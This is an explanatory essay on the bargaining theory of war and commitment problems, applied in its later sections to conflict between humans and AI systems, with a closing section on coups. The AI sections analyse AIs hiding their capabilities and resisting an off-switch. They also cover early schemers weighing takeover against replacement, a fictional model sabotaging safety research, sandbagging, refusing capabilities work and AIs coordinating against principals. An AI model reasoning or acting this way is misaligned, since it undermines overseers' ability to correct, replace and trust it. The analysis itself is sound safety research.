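The left side is A's present strength plus the amount it is about to lose. Suppose war costs each side 0.1, which makes the right side 1.2. If A's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the left side is 1.3, so A fights. If it falls only to 0.5, the left side is 1.1 and a peaceful settlement is possible.

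In the first case, A can expect 1.5 from an immediate war and B 0.3. Suppose B offered A all the territory in round one and 0.55 of it in round two. A would get 1.55 and B 0.45, so both would gain from the deal. But once A's chance of winning has fallen to 0.3, B has no reason to hand over more than 0.4. A knows this in advance, so it attacks even if B makes the offer sincerely.

A smaller fall can also lead to war if A expects B to bargain hard. When A's chance of winning falls to 0.5, A needs at least 0.5 of the territory in round two to make waiting worthwhile. The bargaining range in that round runs from 0.4 to 0.6, so peace is still possible, but if A expects B to push its share down to 0.4, A does better to fight in round one.

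Spreading the decline over several steps makes a settlement easier. Suppose the same period is divided into six short rounds instead of two long ones. The territory is still worth 2 in total, and A's chance of winning falls by 0.1 a round, from 0.8 to 0.3. Fighting at the start is still worth 1.5 to A. But A could now hold the whole territory for two rounds, which is worth 0.67, and then receive up to 0.9 over the remaining four, because B would concede that much in round three to avoid a war. The total is 1.57, so A can do better by keeping the peace. A loses little strength from one round to the next, and the two sides save enough by not fighting to make up for the loss.

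A slow decline doesn't prevent war if a victory would last much longer. Suppose each of the six rounds is as long as one of the original two, so that the territory is worth 6 in total. Fighting at once is worth 4.7 to A. Waiting is worth at most 4.5, from holding the whole territory for two rounds and getting 2.5 over the remaining four. Fighting still reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, but the territory is now worth three times as much. Whether a power shift counts as fast therefore depends on how long the winner would keep the prize.

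In the two-round model, a side with an even chance of winning today never attacks, however much that chance is about to fall. If p_H is 0.5, the left side of the condition is 1 − p_L, which is at most 1, while the right side is always more than 1. B can always make waiting worthwhile for A by handing over the whole territory in round one, since A can't expect more than half of the two rounds' value from a war.

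This protection disappears when more of the future is at stake. If A's chance of winning is 0.3 today but will be 0.1 from the next round on, and six full-length rounds are at stake, fighting now is worth 1.7 to A and waiting is worth at most 1.6. This longer model fits Japan's decision to attack the United States from a position of weakness in 1941 much better than the two-round model does.

### Why the declining side attacks

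In these examples, the declining side starts a preventive war. The challenger has strong reason to avoid fighting while it grows more powerful. Organski, by contrast, expected the challenger to start the fighting.

Fearon argues that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, rather than a later attack by its rival. In the example, when A's chance of winning falls to 0.3 in round two, B would not attack. It would take at least 60 per cent of the territory by agreement, so A prefers to risk a war while it is still strong.

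Fearon illustrates this with Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to drive hard bargains with countries that needed to buy it, though it would not have invaded the United States. The United States led the war to expel Iraq from Kuwait partly to keep it from gaining that bargaining power.

Before the First World War, German leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked Germany or its ally Austria-Hungary, it could have supported the Slavic peoples of the Balkans more boldly, which German and Austrian leaders feared would break up the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in return for being left alone. Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing, because once Russia was stronger,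 Austria would have had to accept a bolder Russian policy.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon, more cautiously, thinks that in 1914 fear of decline made German leaders more willing to risk war, and that other causes, including uncertainty about what rivals would do, also contributed. German leaders accepted a serious risk of war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

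The two sides might escape the problem in two ways. If the declining side could bind itself to fight in round two rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position would not collapse, so it would have no need to attack early. But the threat is hard to believe, because the declining side would be better off giving in when the time came. Alternatively, the rising side could give away some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon sees this in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Such a transfer works better than a promise because it changes what the rising side will be able to do.

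### Powell's common mechanism

Preventive war is one of three commitment problems that Fearon identified. The others are a strong first-strike advantage and a dispute over something that is itself a source of power. Powell shows that all three follow from one condition.

For each side, work out what it could secure for itself by fighting. The difference between the total value at stake and the sum of these two amounts is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. War breaks out if, from one round to the next, the amount that the rising side can secure grows by more than this surplus. In symbols, it breaks out if

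δM_R(t + 1) − M_R(t) > V − [M_R(t) + M_D(t)]

Here M_R and M_D are the amounts that the rising and declining sides could secure by fighting, V is the total value of everything still to come, and δ is a number below 1 that measures how much the parties value the next round compared with this one.

If both rounds of the two-round example count equally, δ is 1. In round one B can then secure 0.3 and A 1.5 out of a total of 2, which leaves a surplus of 0.2. If A's chance falls to 0.3, B can secure 0.6 in round two. B's gain of 0.3 is larger than the surplus, so A fights. If A's chance falls only to 0.5, B can secure 0.4 and gains 0.1, which the surplus can cover.

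A first-strike advantage meets the same condition even though neither side is growing. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched and war destroys a fifth of the territory, but whoever attacks first has a 65 per cent chance of winning. Attacking first is then worth 52 per cent of the territory to each side (0.65 times 0.8), and no division can give both sides that much. A side that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to strike first, so its own chance of winning may fall at once from 65 to 35 per cent. If striking first raises the chance of winning only to 60 per cent, each side needs 48 per cent of the territory, and a peaceful division can satisfy both.

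Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage this large has often caused a war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 thought that striking first mattered a great deal, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such an advantage more plausibly narrows the bargaining range, which makes every other disagreement more dangerous.

Powell's argument also extends to internally divided governments. Suppose war destroys a tenth of the territory and a country has a 60 per cent chance of winning. If the country acted as one, it would accept 54 per cent of the territory, and its rival would concede up to 64 per cent. But suppose the faction in power gets 80 per cent of whatever the country has, and would get 20 per cent if the other faction replaced it. It has a 50 per cent chance of staying in power in peacetime, and a 90 per cent chance if the country fights and wins.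 This faction won't settle for less than about 80 per cent of the territory, far more than the 64 per cent the rival will concede. Both factions would gain from peace if the one out of power could commit to sharing the benefits, but it can't be held to that promise once it takes over.

Powell describes another route to war that doesn't depend on a power shift. In most of these models peace costs nothing, but a real state may have to pay for an army every year to deter an attack. If the army costs enough, trying to remove the threat permanently may look cheaper. President Eisenhower raised this possibility in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state about the Soviet Union, which did not yet have a large nuclear force. He worried that the cost of staying far enough ahead might eventually force the United States to consider starting a war at the best available moment, though it never started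 one.

### Bargaining over the Golan Heights

In the examples so far, strength changed for reasons outside the bargaining. A concession can also change it, because land, factories and mountain passes help a state to fight. A state may therefore worry that one concession will lead to another until it has nothing left, and that it might as well fight over the first.

Fearon (1996) found in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* that this reasoning is incomplete. In his model, one state repeatedly demands territory, the other concedes or fights, and the land each holds determines its chance of winning a war in the next round. If that chance changes smoothly as land changes hands, the two never fight. The state making demands keeps each one small enough that its rival prefers conceding to fighting, an approach strategists call salami tactics.

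The slices can be very thin. If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, each slice is c(1 − δ)², where c is the cost of war to the state giving way. If c is 1, the value of holding all the land for one round, and δ is 0.9, each slice is 1 per cent of the land. A state that begins with half the land then disappears after about 50 rounds without a war.

A state that gives up land to avoid war isn't always eliminated. If a little extra land greatly changes the odds of winning when the two sides are nearly equal, the side that starts ahead takes most or all of the other's land. If it changes the odds only slightly, the concessions shrink and the two sides settle at a roughly even division, almost regardless of where they started. A state that can defend itself well with little land has less to fear from giving some up.

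War becomes possible when a small transfer of territory would sharply change each side's odds of winning. The standard example is the Golan Heights, a plateau overlooking northern Israel that Israel captured from Syria in the Six-Day War of 1967. Holding it gives a military advantage out of proportion to its area. Both sides might prefer some division of the land to a war, but the one that gives up the heights has to trust the other not to use them to demand more. The main obstacle to a division is that neither side can commit to ignoring this advantage, although to an outsider the land itself may look indivisible.

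Fearon suggests that a similar fear contributed to the Winter War of 1939 between Finland and the Soviet Union. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns were reluctant to give them up, partly because they expected him to use the new position to press for more, as he had just done in the Baltic states. Finland lost far more in the war than the islands were worth to it.

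In Fearon's model, a territorial transfer that causes a jump of any size in the chance of winning a war can lead to war if the two sides are patient enough. Rivers and ridges can produce such jumps and are common, so wars over territory would be very hard to avoid. Powell traces this result to the assumption that war causes a one-off loss, which becomes trivial compared with an endless future. If war instead destroys a fraction d of all future benefits, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to cause a war. When d is 0.2, the transfer must change the chance of winning by 25 percentage points, which Powell considers much less plausible for an ordinary piece of ground.

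### When a side chooses whether to grow

A state can't easily stop its population or economy from growing, but it decides whether to build a new weapon. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro asked how the threat of preventive war affects that decision.

In the two-round example, suppose that A's chance will fall from 0.8 to 0.3 only if B builds a weapon, which takes until round two to finish. If A can see the work begin, it attacks, and B can expect 0.3 from the war. If B doesn't build, A's chance stays at 0.8, and any settlement gives B between 0.3 and 0.5 over the two rounds. B therefore gains nothing by starting the weapon, even before counting the cost of materials, so it doesn't build and A has no reason to attack. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a 2013 research summary on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, explains that a commitment problem never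 causes war by itself if military investments are fully visible and take time to pay off.

A preventive war then requires uncertainty. Suppose A can't tell whether B is building the weapon. The two sides currently divide the territory 0.8 to 0.2, and the split will stay the same in round two unless B has armed, which would reduce A's share to 0.3. Over the two rounds, waiting is worth 1.6 to A if B isn't arming and 1.1 if it is, while fighting is worth 1.5. A therefore attacks if it thinks the chance that B is arming is above 20 per cent. A government that attacked at that threshold would be attacking a country with no programme four times out of five. If A lost 0.3 from the war instead of 0.1, the threshold would be 60 per cent.

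B can't easily remove the suspicion by denying it. If A attacked only when it had proof, B would have a strong reason to arm in secret, and it would deny arming whether or not it did. The blog post gives the example of Iran, which insisted that its nuclear programme was peaceful and would have said the same if it wanted a bomb. Inspections can help only if they would probably find any weapon that existed.

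Debs and Monteiro apply this argument to the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. On their account, American leaders thought a nuclear-armed Iraq would greatly change the balance of power, expected their losses from a war to be small by comparison, and could not be sure that Iraq had no weapons programme. They attacked on suspicion, and investigators later found no active nuclear programme. The case fits the model well in that respect, but historians still disagree about how much the fear of such weapons drove the decision to invade.

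Visibility also doesn't always deter a build-up. Before 1914, Russia expanded its army largely where its rivals could see it, despite the risk of a German attack. Deterrence works only if the rising side believes that its rival would attack and could do so before the new strength was ready.

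## Humans and AI as parties to a bargain

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies the bargaining theory of war to conflict between humans and AI systems. He accepts that most rivals settle, but thinks the conditions that help human rivals settle may be missing between humans and AIs, so the two could fight even if each chose its best strategy.

He limits the argument to AIs that have goals in conflict with human goals, can anticipate other parties' decisions and plan around them, and have roughly human-level power. He sets aside much weaker systems because they pose little risk, and vastly stronger ones because they would lose almost nothing by fighting.

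The assumption of conflicting goals has little support. Goldstein points to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which began producing racist and sexist tweets soon after its release in 2016, and to Google DeepMind's list of almost 100 documented failures. These cases show that developers often don't get the behaviour they intended, but not that an AI would want anything badly enough to fight over it. The rest of his argument is best read as conditional on an AI wanting something that much.

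Bargaining also needs parties that can reach a decision and stick to it. Goldstein thinks AIs could act together without a state of their own. They might poll one another online, pool money in digital currencies and punish uncooperative systems with cyberattacks. Or they might fight a civil war inside existing countries, like an ethnic group with few rights. A loose group of AIs could do a lot of damage even if none of them could agree to peace on behalf of the rest, which would make a settlement harder to reach than a two-party model implies.

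### Disagreement about who would win

With the AI side in the place of Powell's state A, the bargaining range runs from p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d, where p is the AI side's chance of winning and d the fraction of the disputed resources that a war would destroy. (Goldstein's text gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is what humans can expect from fighting.)

If the two sides disagree about p, write p_A for the AI's estimate of its own chance and p_H for the humans' estimate of the AI's chance. No deal satisfies both sides if

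p_A − p_H > d / (1 − d)

When war destroys a fifth of the resources, the right side is 0.25, so the estimates have to differ by more than 25 percentage points for war to break out. An AI that puts its chance of winning at 60 per cent wants at least 0.48 of the resources. Humans who put that chance at 30 per cent will concede at most 0.44, so the two sides fight. If the humans' estimate were 40 per cent, they would concede up to 0.52 and a deal would be possible.

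Goldstein expects large disagreements because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. States that go to war have often fought before, with weapons already used in war, but no AI has ever fought humanity. AIs also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar settings, and developers can't read an AI's plans from its internal workings.

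Disagreement isn't certain, because two parties can both be very unsure and still arrive at similar odds. Goldstein answers that AIs and humans may analyse the same evidence differently, and that many people may never think of an AI as an opponent. In the example, people who are certain of winning would concede only 0.2, and an AI that put its chance of winning above 25 per cent would refuse.

An AI would also find it harder than a state to prove its strength. A government can parade its missiles and still have them the next day. An AI that demonstrates a way to break into its developer's computers will probably lose that option, because engineers will fix the flaw, and the AI may also be retrained or switched off. It therefore has a strong reason to hide its abilities, even when revealing them would make a settlement possible.

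### Missing limits on a war

Goldstein's third cause, after disagreement and power shifts, concerns the limits that keep a war from spreading. Enemies often hold back without a formal agreement by stopping at a line both recognise, such as a coast, a river or the first use of nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called such lines focal points. Many depend on the two sides being alike, since each side spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. AIs may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

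Goldstein models this as a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a side does better by choosing limited war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Without familiar lines or past wars to go by, it may have little reason to think so.

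But a lack of limits could also make war less likely to begin. If both sides expect a war to destroy half of everything, d/(1 − d) equals 1, and no disagreement about the odds is large enough to rule out a deal. Goldstein's third cause therefore gives more reason to think a war would be terrible than to think one would start.

### The off-switch and the right to self-improve

Some concessions, such as ceding the Golan Heights, change how strong each side will be in the next round of bargaining. Goldstein argues that accepting an off-switch is another. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, and humans can then demand more.

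Suppose an AI without an off-switch has an even chance of winning a conflict with humans, a working switch would cut this to 10 per cent, and war destroys a fifth of what is at stake. The AI can expect 0.4 of the original stakes from fighting now, so it wants at least that much in return for accepting the switch. Humans would be willing to promise it 0.5. But once the switch is in place, they would rather fight than concede more than 0.28. An AI that foresees this refuses the deal, although both sides would do better than by fighting if humans kept their promise.

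A weaker switch is easier to agree on. If it cut the AI's chance only to 30 per cent, humans would afterwards concede up to 0.44 to avoid a fight, so they would still be willing to keep a promise of 0.4. Several small restrictions may also succeed where one large one fails, like the thin slices of land in Fearon's model. Operators who tightened their control gradually might meet no resistance at any step. AIs could avoid resistance from their operators in the same way, by collecting permissions gradually.

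Humans currently control the off switch, so they don't need to bargain for it. The bargain Goldstein describes arises only when an AI can disable the switch or has moved out of its reach. Until then, the hard concession would be for humans to give up the switch, and with it their means of punishing an AI that broke its side of a deal.

The same difficulty applies to an AI's right to improve itself. Suppose the AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning a fight against humans now and would have an 80 per cent chance after improving. Humans can expect 0.56 from fighting now. The AI might offer them 0.6 permanently in return for permission to improve, but once it had improved it would concede no more than 0.36, so humans refuse.

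Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because allowing limited self-improvement also allows a limited power shift. In the model, however, a compromise is possible if the improvement raises the AI's chance only to 50 per cent. The AI would then still concede up to 0.6, which is more than the 0.56 humans need. Keeping the improvement limited would be harder, because an AI that has just become more capable is probably better at finding and concealing the next improvement. Humans could see a new data centre being built and object in time, but they might see no sign of a better training method.

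### Humanity as the declining side

If AIs as a group keep getting stronger, humanity is the declining side, and the theory predicts that humans will take preventive action. Goldstein's examples of such action by states include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. He adds that AIs might expect an attack by humans and strike first. In the two-round model, a side has the greatest incentive to act early when it is strong now but about to lose most of its strength. Humanity is in that position if Goldstein's assumptions hold.

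A rival state grows through the efforts of its own people, and stopping it usually takes force. AI systems have so far grown stronger mainly because people train larger models and give them more to do, so people could halt the shift in power without force, by stopping. They would lose the benefits of better AI, and a company or country that stopped alone would bear that loss while its competitors carried on. The theory predicts that humanity would take preventive action if it acted as one party, but it predicts much less about rival developers, each of which may gain from the next model even if all of them together would be safer without it.

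### The model that expects a replacement

An individual AI model's chance of achieving its goals may be falling even as AI in general becomes more powerful, because its developers may retrain it until its goals change or abandon it for a newer model. If so, the model is a declining side too, and it may have reason to act early, even if poorly prepared.

*Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument about a model that knows it is still in training and has a goal its developers never intended. The developers see little difference between one strange goal and another, but having its goal replaced would be a catastrophe for the model. They might also drop the project for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a board dispute. The post suggests that the model would weigh how fast its goal is decaying against how fast its chance of success is improving.

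Suppose the model's chance of success is 20 per cent now and will be 22 per cent next month. If the risk of losing its goal or its opportunity in that month is 5 per cent, waiting gives it a 20.9 per cent chance overall, so it waits. If the risk is 15 per cent, waiting gives it only an 18.7 per cent chance, so it does better to act now.

The calculation leaves out the value of being replaced peacefully. With the same payoffs as in the earlier examples (1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.05 subtracted for trying), a 20 per cent chance of success today makes acting now worth 0.15 to the model. There is a 90 per cent chance that its developers will replace it before next year, but if they don't, its chance of success will be 80 per cent. Waiting is therefore worth 0.075 plus 0.9 times the value it places on peaceful replacement. If it places no value on replacement, it acts now, even though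 it will probably fail. If replacement is worth more than about 0.083 to it, it waits, so a modest interest in what happens after its retirement is enough to keep it obedient.

The post lists several ways its argument could fail. The model might learn to manipulate its training so that its goal survives, which is known as gradient hacking. It might find a way to bind its later self. Or its new goal might be close enough to the old one for the loss to be tolerable. If a model can protect its goal before it is able to attempt a takeover, training gives it no reason to attempt one early.

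Commenters disagreed about how carefully such a model would reason. One expected that any system with more than about a 5 per cent chance of permanently disempowering humanity would think quite rationally. Another replied that a model might understand the world well and still reason badly about its own values and future selves, because training had never selected for reasoning well about them. If so, some models might rebel earlier than the calculation would justify, and others might wait too long.

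If weak models do rebel early, their failures could warn people. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?*, a forum post, imagines a model at 70 to 120 per cent of human ability whose developers may discard it after testing. The model has little reason to leave the attempt to later models, because it expects them to have different goals, and a very valuable prize may justify trying even at poor odds. The post says that some failed attempts would hopefully frighten people into greater caution, but that development might jump from 25 to 300 per cent of human ability and skip the warning stage.

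*Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts from the same point but reaches a different prediction. A schemer is an AI that hides its misalignment to gain power later. In the post's opening story, set in 2028, a misaligned model called CoCo-Q wants to seize power but never tries, because no opportunity is worth the risk of getting caught. It occasionally sabotages safety research instead. A more capable successor, also misaligned, is deployed nine months later, and AIs eventually take over.

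CoCo-Q's restraint fits the inequality. Redwood Research counts a misaligned AI as early if it has at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future. If the acts required reduce its payoff by 0.05, an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success is worth −0.04, which is worse than being replaced and getting nothing. Desperation greatly lowers the chance of success at which defection becomes worthwhile, but not to 1 per cent. The prediction of early revolt therefore applies mainly to models with a small but real chance of success and little to gain from leaving quietly.

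Sabotage would help a model that is going to be replaced only if something it values could still come about later. Redwood doubts that the model's successor would happen to share its goals, that the model could secretly train the successor to share them, or that a later AI would reward it for its help. The developer failed to give the model the right goals even while working openly, and the model would have to train its successor in secret. Redwood concludes that many early schemers might do better by revealing their misalignment to humans in exchange for compensation.

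A model could also object to its replacement without attacking anyone. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that AIs have reason not to help build their successors if they doubt those successors will share their values. Refusal is a form of defection, but an AI can refuse even if it has no chance of beating humanity, and developers would probably notice refusal sooner than sabotage.

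### How sudden the shift is likely to be

Goldstein's case for a dangerous power shift depends partly on the shift being fast and discontinuous. But the first of his three reasons to expect a shift points towards a smooth one, which a declining side could see coming. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Jared Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) found that a model's prediction error falls steadily as its developers use more data and computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power cut the error by roughly a tenth, across many orders of magnitude.

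His second reason is stronger evidence for sudden change. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small models scored no better than chance until, beyond a certain size, performance rose sharply. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the scoring, which can make gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a model has to get all ten digits of an answer right to score anything. If it gets each digit right 80 per cent of the time, it gets the full answer right 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per digit, that rises to 35 per cent, and at 98 per cent, to 82 per cent.

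This reply is less reassuring about conflict than about language tasks. A plan to seize power may also need ten steps to go right in a row, and failing at the ninth may be as bad as failing at the first. If so, the chance of winning would rise steeply as the AI became steadily more reliable, however the researchers chose to score the steps. The human side might be able to forecast the rise, but only if it knew how many steps there were and how reliable the AI was at each.

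Measured AI capabilities grew rapidly up to 2026, with no obvious break in recent years. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025), though a later correction lowered recent values by up to a fifth. The length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the best models have reached that limit, so it can no longer tell from these tasks whether growth has sped up again.

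The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. It found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Its data to September 2026 give a similar rate of 14 points a year, so the pace increased once and then stayed roughly steady.

Goldstein's third reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AIs speed up the research that produces better AIs. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, argues that recent evidence that advanced AI will arrive earlier also makes explosive progress of this kind more likely. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in 2026 that it had not found a sustained doubling in the pace of its research. By its own measure, though, the share of its AI research that Claude led rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The loop Goldstein fears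 may therefore have started without yet having the effect he predicts.

In bargaining theory, a power shift is fast if the chance of winning moves a long way between one opportunity to revise the terms and the next. If war destroys a fifth of all future benefits, Powell's condition requires a move of about 25 percentage points. Suppose the AI side's chance rises steadily from 0 to 100 per cent over two years. If the parties can revise their agreement every month, the chance moves about 4 points each time, and they can keep settling. If revision requires a law that takes two years to pass, the whole shift happens within a single round. Even smooth growth in AI capabilities can therefore be too fast for human institutions. If the length of the tasks that AIs can manage doubles every four months, it would grow 64-fold while legislators worked on that law.

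### Whether trade would be better than a fight

Matthew Barnett argues that lawful trade would serve a misaligned AI better than war. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he suggests that AIs with legal personhood could take jobs and exchange their labour for property within existing institutions. He thinks even unaligned AIs might leave humans better off, because trade can benefit both parties.

Bargaining theory supports him on one important point, that conflicting goals alone are not enough to explain a war, whether between states or between humans and AIs. Its standard models already assume that each side cares only about its own share.

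One reply is that misjudgement could make trade impossible. Suppose the AIs think they have a 99 per cent chance of winning a war, while humans think the AIs have a 50 per cent chance. By the condition above, no deal exists unless war would destroy at least about a third of the resources. Barnett answered that humans already misjudge one another, yet most people are not living through a war at any given time. His critic responded that people can learn from a long record of human wars but have no record of wars with AIs. This seems right, but it doesn't establish how large the misjudgement would be.

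Other critics doubt the law would hold. Suppose AIs came to own 95 per cent of all capital within a few years but had no vote. Governments would be tempted to tax most of it away, and the AIs would want some force of their own to prevent this. Humans might own a great deal but produce very little, and new rulers have often dispossessed such groups, as communist governments did with landlords. Barnett accepts that a very rapid transfer of power is a real problem, and thinks it a better argument than the usual story of a sudden strike.

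Barnett's case is most convincing while many AIs of similar strength depend on the same courts and markets, and while governments can still enforce a judgement against any of them. A contract protects the weaker party because someone stronger than both parties can enforce it. If the AIs become stronger than the enforcer, humans have to rely on the AIs finding it convenient to keep the contract, and the commitment problem returns.

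### Whether AIs could make binding promises

AIs might be able to solve the commitment problem in ways that states can't. *Freeing Thucydides* (2026), a LessWrong post that describes itself as speculative, observes that rival states have never had an enforcer they all trusted with enough force to bind them. An AI might fill that role if its makers could guarantee that it would follow fixed rules indefinitely. The American states did something similar when they handed control of force to a federal government. Rivals could also hold their AIs in joint custody, train a new AI together to enforce the agreement, or have their AIs inspect each other's internal parameters, which is not possible with the minds of government ministers.

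The author acknowledges that a jointly trained AI would be very hard to verify, because inspecting its parameters doesn't by itself reveal how it will behave, someone could sabotage it, and every method of checking needs checking too. He or she thinks partial verification may be enough, because the parties would accept some remaining risk to avoid a war. A commenter objected that higher stakes could also make rivals less willing to tolerate that risk, and asked whether AI would improve cooperation faster than it raised the danger of one party taking everything.

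The argument also works much better for states that use AIs they trust than for humans facing an AI they don't. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, another LessWrong post, examines deals with untrusted AIs. A model can often prove at once that it is misaligned, for instance by showing that it has been underperforming on purpose. Its promise never to seize power is much harder to check, and humans may not learn for years whether it kept that promise. A model may also pursue different goals in different settings, so that an agreement made in one conversation doesn't affect what it does in another.

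Human promises are doubtful as well. Developers can train false beliefs into a model, so it may be unable to tell a real offer from a test. It can't sue if they refuse to pay, and even an honest company lacks the authority to commit a government or later generations. The post's author thinks people can avoid some of these problems by paying at once, in a form they can't take back, for things they can verify immediately. Developers may not need such deals while their controls work well, and a much stronger model may not accept anything they can credibly offer, so fast progress could leave little time for deals in between.

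Advanced AIs might learn to make reliable agreements with one another well before humans can make them with AIs. If AIs could read each other's parameters and humans couldn't interpret the results, the ability to make reliable agreements, which might keep the peace between states, would make it easier for AIs to act together against their principals.

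## Why an army strong enough to overthrow its ruler often does not

A government facing the guardianship dilemma can either build a strong army and risk a coup, or keep its army weak and risk losing to an enemy. Costa Rica has no army, but few governments feel safe enough to copy it.

An army resembles an AI system more closely than a rival state does, because its ruler creates it and decides how strong to make it. Britain had no such control over imperial Germany. The weapons and access that make soldiers useful also make them dangerous, much as an AI that can run a company's computer systems could also damage them.

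Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that almost half of the leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 involved the military. Yet most armies obey their rulers in most years, including many that could probably seize power.

### The enemy an army would inherit

One reason such an army obeys, according to *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015), is that overthrowing a government doesn't remove its enemies, so officers who seize power have to face them. When Mali's army deposed President Amadou Toumani Touré in March 2012, it inherited his war against Tuareg rebels.

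The model has two players, a ruler and a general. The ruler moves first and picks a general from a social group whose members get a benefit b from the existing order, on a scale where 0 is death or prison and 1 is ruling the country. She also picks how competent he is and how much to spend on his forces. The army's effective strength, x, is his competence multiplied by that spending.

The general then stays loyal or attempts a coup. An attempt lowers his payoff by c whether or not it succeeds. The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1, so a coup succeeds with probability x/(x + 1). Finally, an enemy of strength T attacks, either a foreign army or a rebellion at home. If the general is still in place, as servant or as new ruler, he beats the enemy with probability x/(x + T). If his coup failed, the ruler has to fight the enemy herself. The general gets b if he stayed loyal and beats the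 enemy, 1 if he took over and beats the enemy, and 0 if he loses to the guards or the enemy.

He stays loyal if

[x/(x + T)] × [x/(x + 1) − b] ≤ c

The second bracket is his expected gain from a coup if the enemy could be ignored. The first is his chance of surviving the enemy to enjoy it. Solving for T gives the condition as McMahon and Slantchev state it:

T ≥ (x/c) × [x/(x + 1) − (b + c)]

Suppose b is 0.25 and c is 0.3, as in the paper's illustrations, and the army has strength 4, so a coup would succeed 80 per cent of the time. Against an enemy of strength 1, a coup is worth 0.34 to the general and loyalty only 0.2, so he rebels. Against an enemy of strength 4, a coup is worth 0.1 and loyalty 0.125, so he obeys. The stronger enemy makes both ruling and serving less valuable, but the general still loses 0.3 by attempting a coup. In the terms used for AI, a stronger enemy reduces S and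 C together and leaves k unchanged.

With these values, a general whose coup would succeed up to 55 per cent of the time stays loyal even if there is no enemy, because b and c together outweigh his prospects. Above 55 per cent, the ruler has to be careful how strong an army she gives him. Suppose he is 16 times as competent as she is and she faces the enemy of strength 1. Counting the expense, her best defence would be an army of strength 3, which would win 75 per cent of the time. But that army would turn on her, so she cuts its strength to about 2.2 and accepts a 69 per cent chance of winning. Against the enemy of strength 4, the army she wants has a strength of 4, and she can build it safely. It stays loyal although it is nearly twice as strong as the army she built against the weaker enemy, but the regime now has only an even chance of surviving.

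McMahon and Slantchev see both situations in the Middle East and North Africa. Saddam Hussein loosened his restrictions on the Iraqi army when the war with Iran threatened the state's survival. Muammar Qaddafi, who had himself taken power in a coup and faced only moderate threats for most of his rule, deliberately kept Libya's army weak.

### Coups from misjudged threats

If the ruler and the general both know how strong the enemy is, the model predicts no coups, because the ruler can always cut the army back to a safe size. Real coups are common, and McMahon and Slantchev think they happen because rulers choose the army's size with incomplete information about the enemy. Generals specialise in assessing enemies and usually know more about them than the ruler does.

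Suppose the ruler expects an enemy of strength 4 and builds the larger army, but the general knows the enemy's strength is only 1. He attempts a coup, with an 80 per cent chance of success. If she makes the opposite mistake and builds the smaller army, it stays loyal but has only about a 35 per cent chance of beating the stronger enemy. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about threats, rather than the threats themselves, causes coups. A company that relied on an AI both to assess cyberattacks and to stop them could face the same difficulty in deciding how much access to give it.

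McMahon and Slantchev cite two statistical studies that fit this account. Varun Piplani and Caitlin Talmadge found that coups were less likely when a country was at war, especially a long one, and Cemal Eren Arbatli and Ekim Arbatli found that even an international crisis lowered the risk. McMahon and Slantchev's explanation is that a war leaves little room for disagreement about whether the enemy is dangerous, while a long peace leaves a lot.

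The evidence supports the model less than it may seem to, because the results have other explanations. Piplani and Talmadge argue that officers at the front have fewer opportunities for a coup and know less about who would join them. Arbatli and Arbatli argue that a crisis rallies people round the government and makes its promises to the army more believable. Governments that already feel safe from their generals may also be readier to risk a war. None of these explanations requires the general to know more than the ruler, and nobody has directly measured how far the two disagree about a threat.

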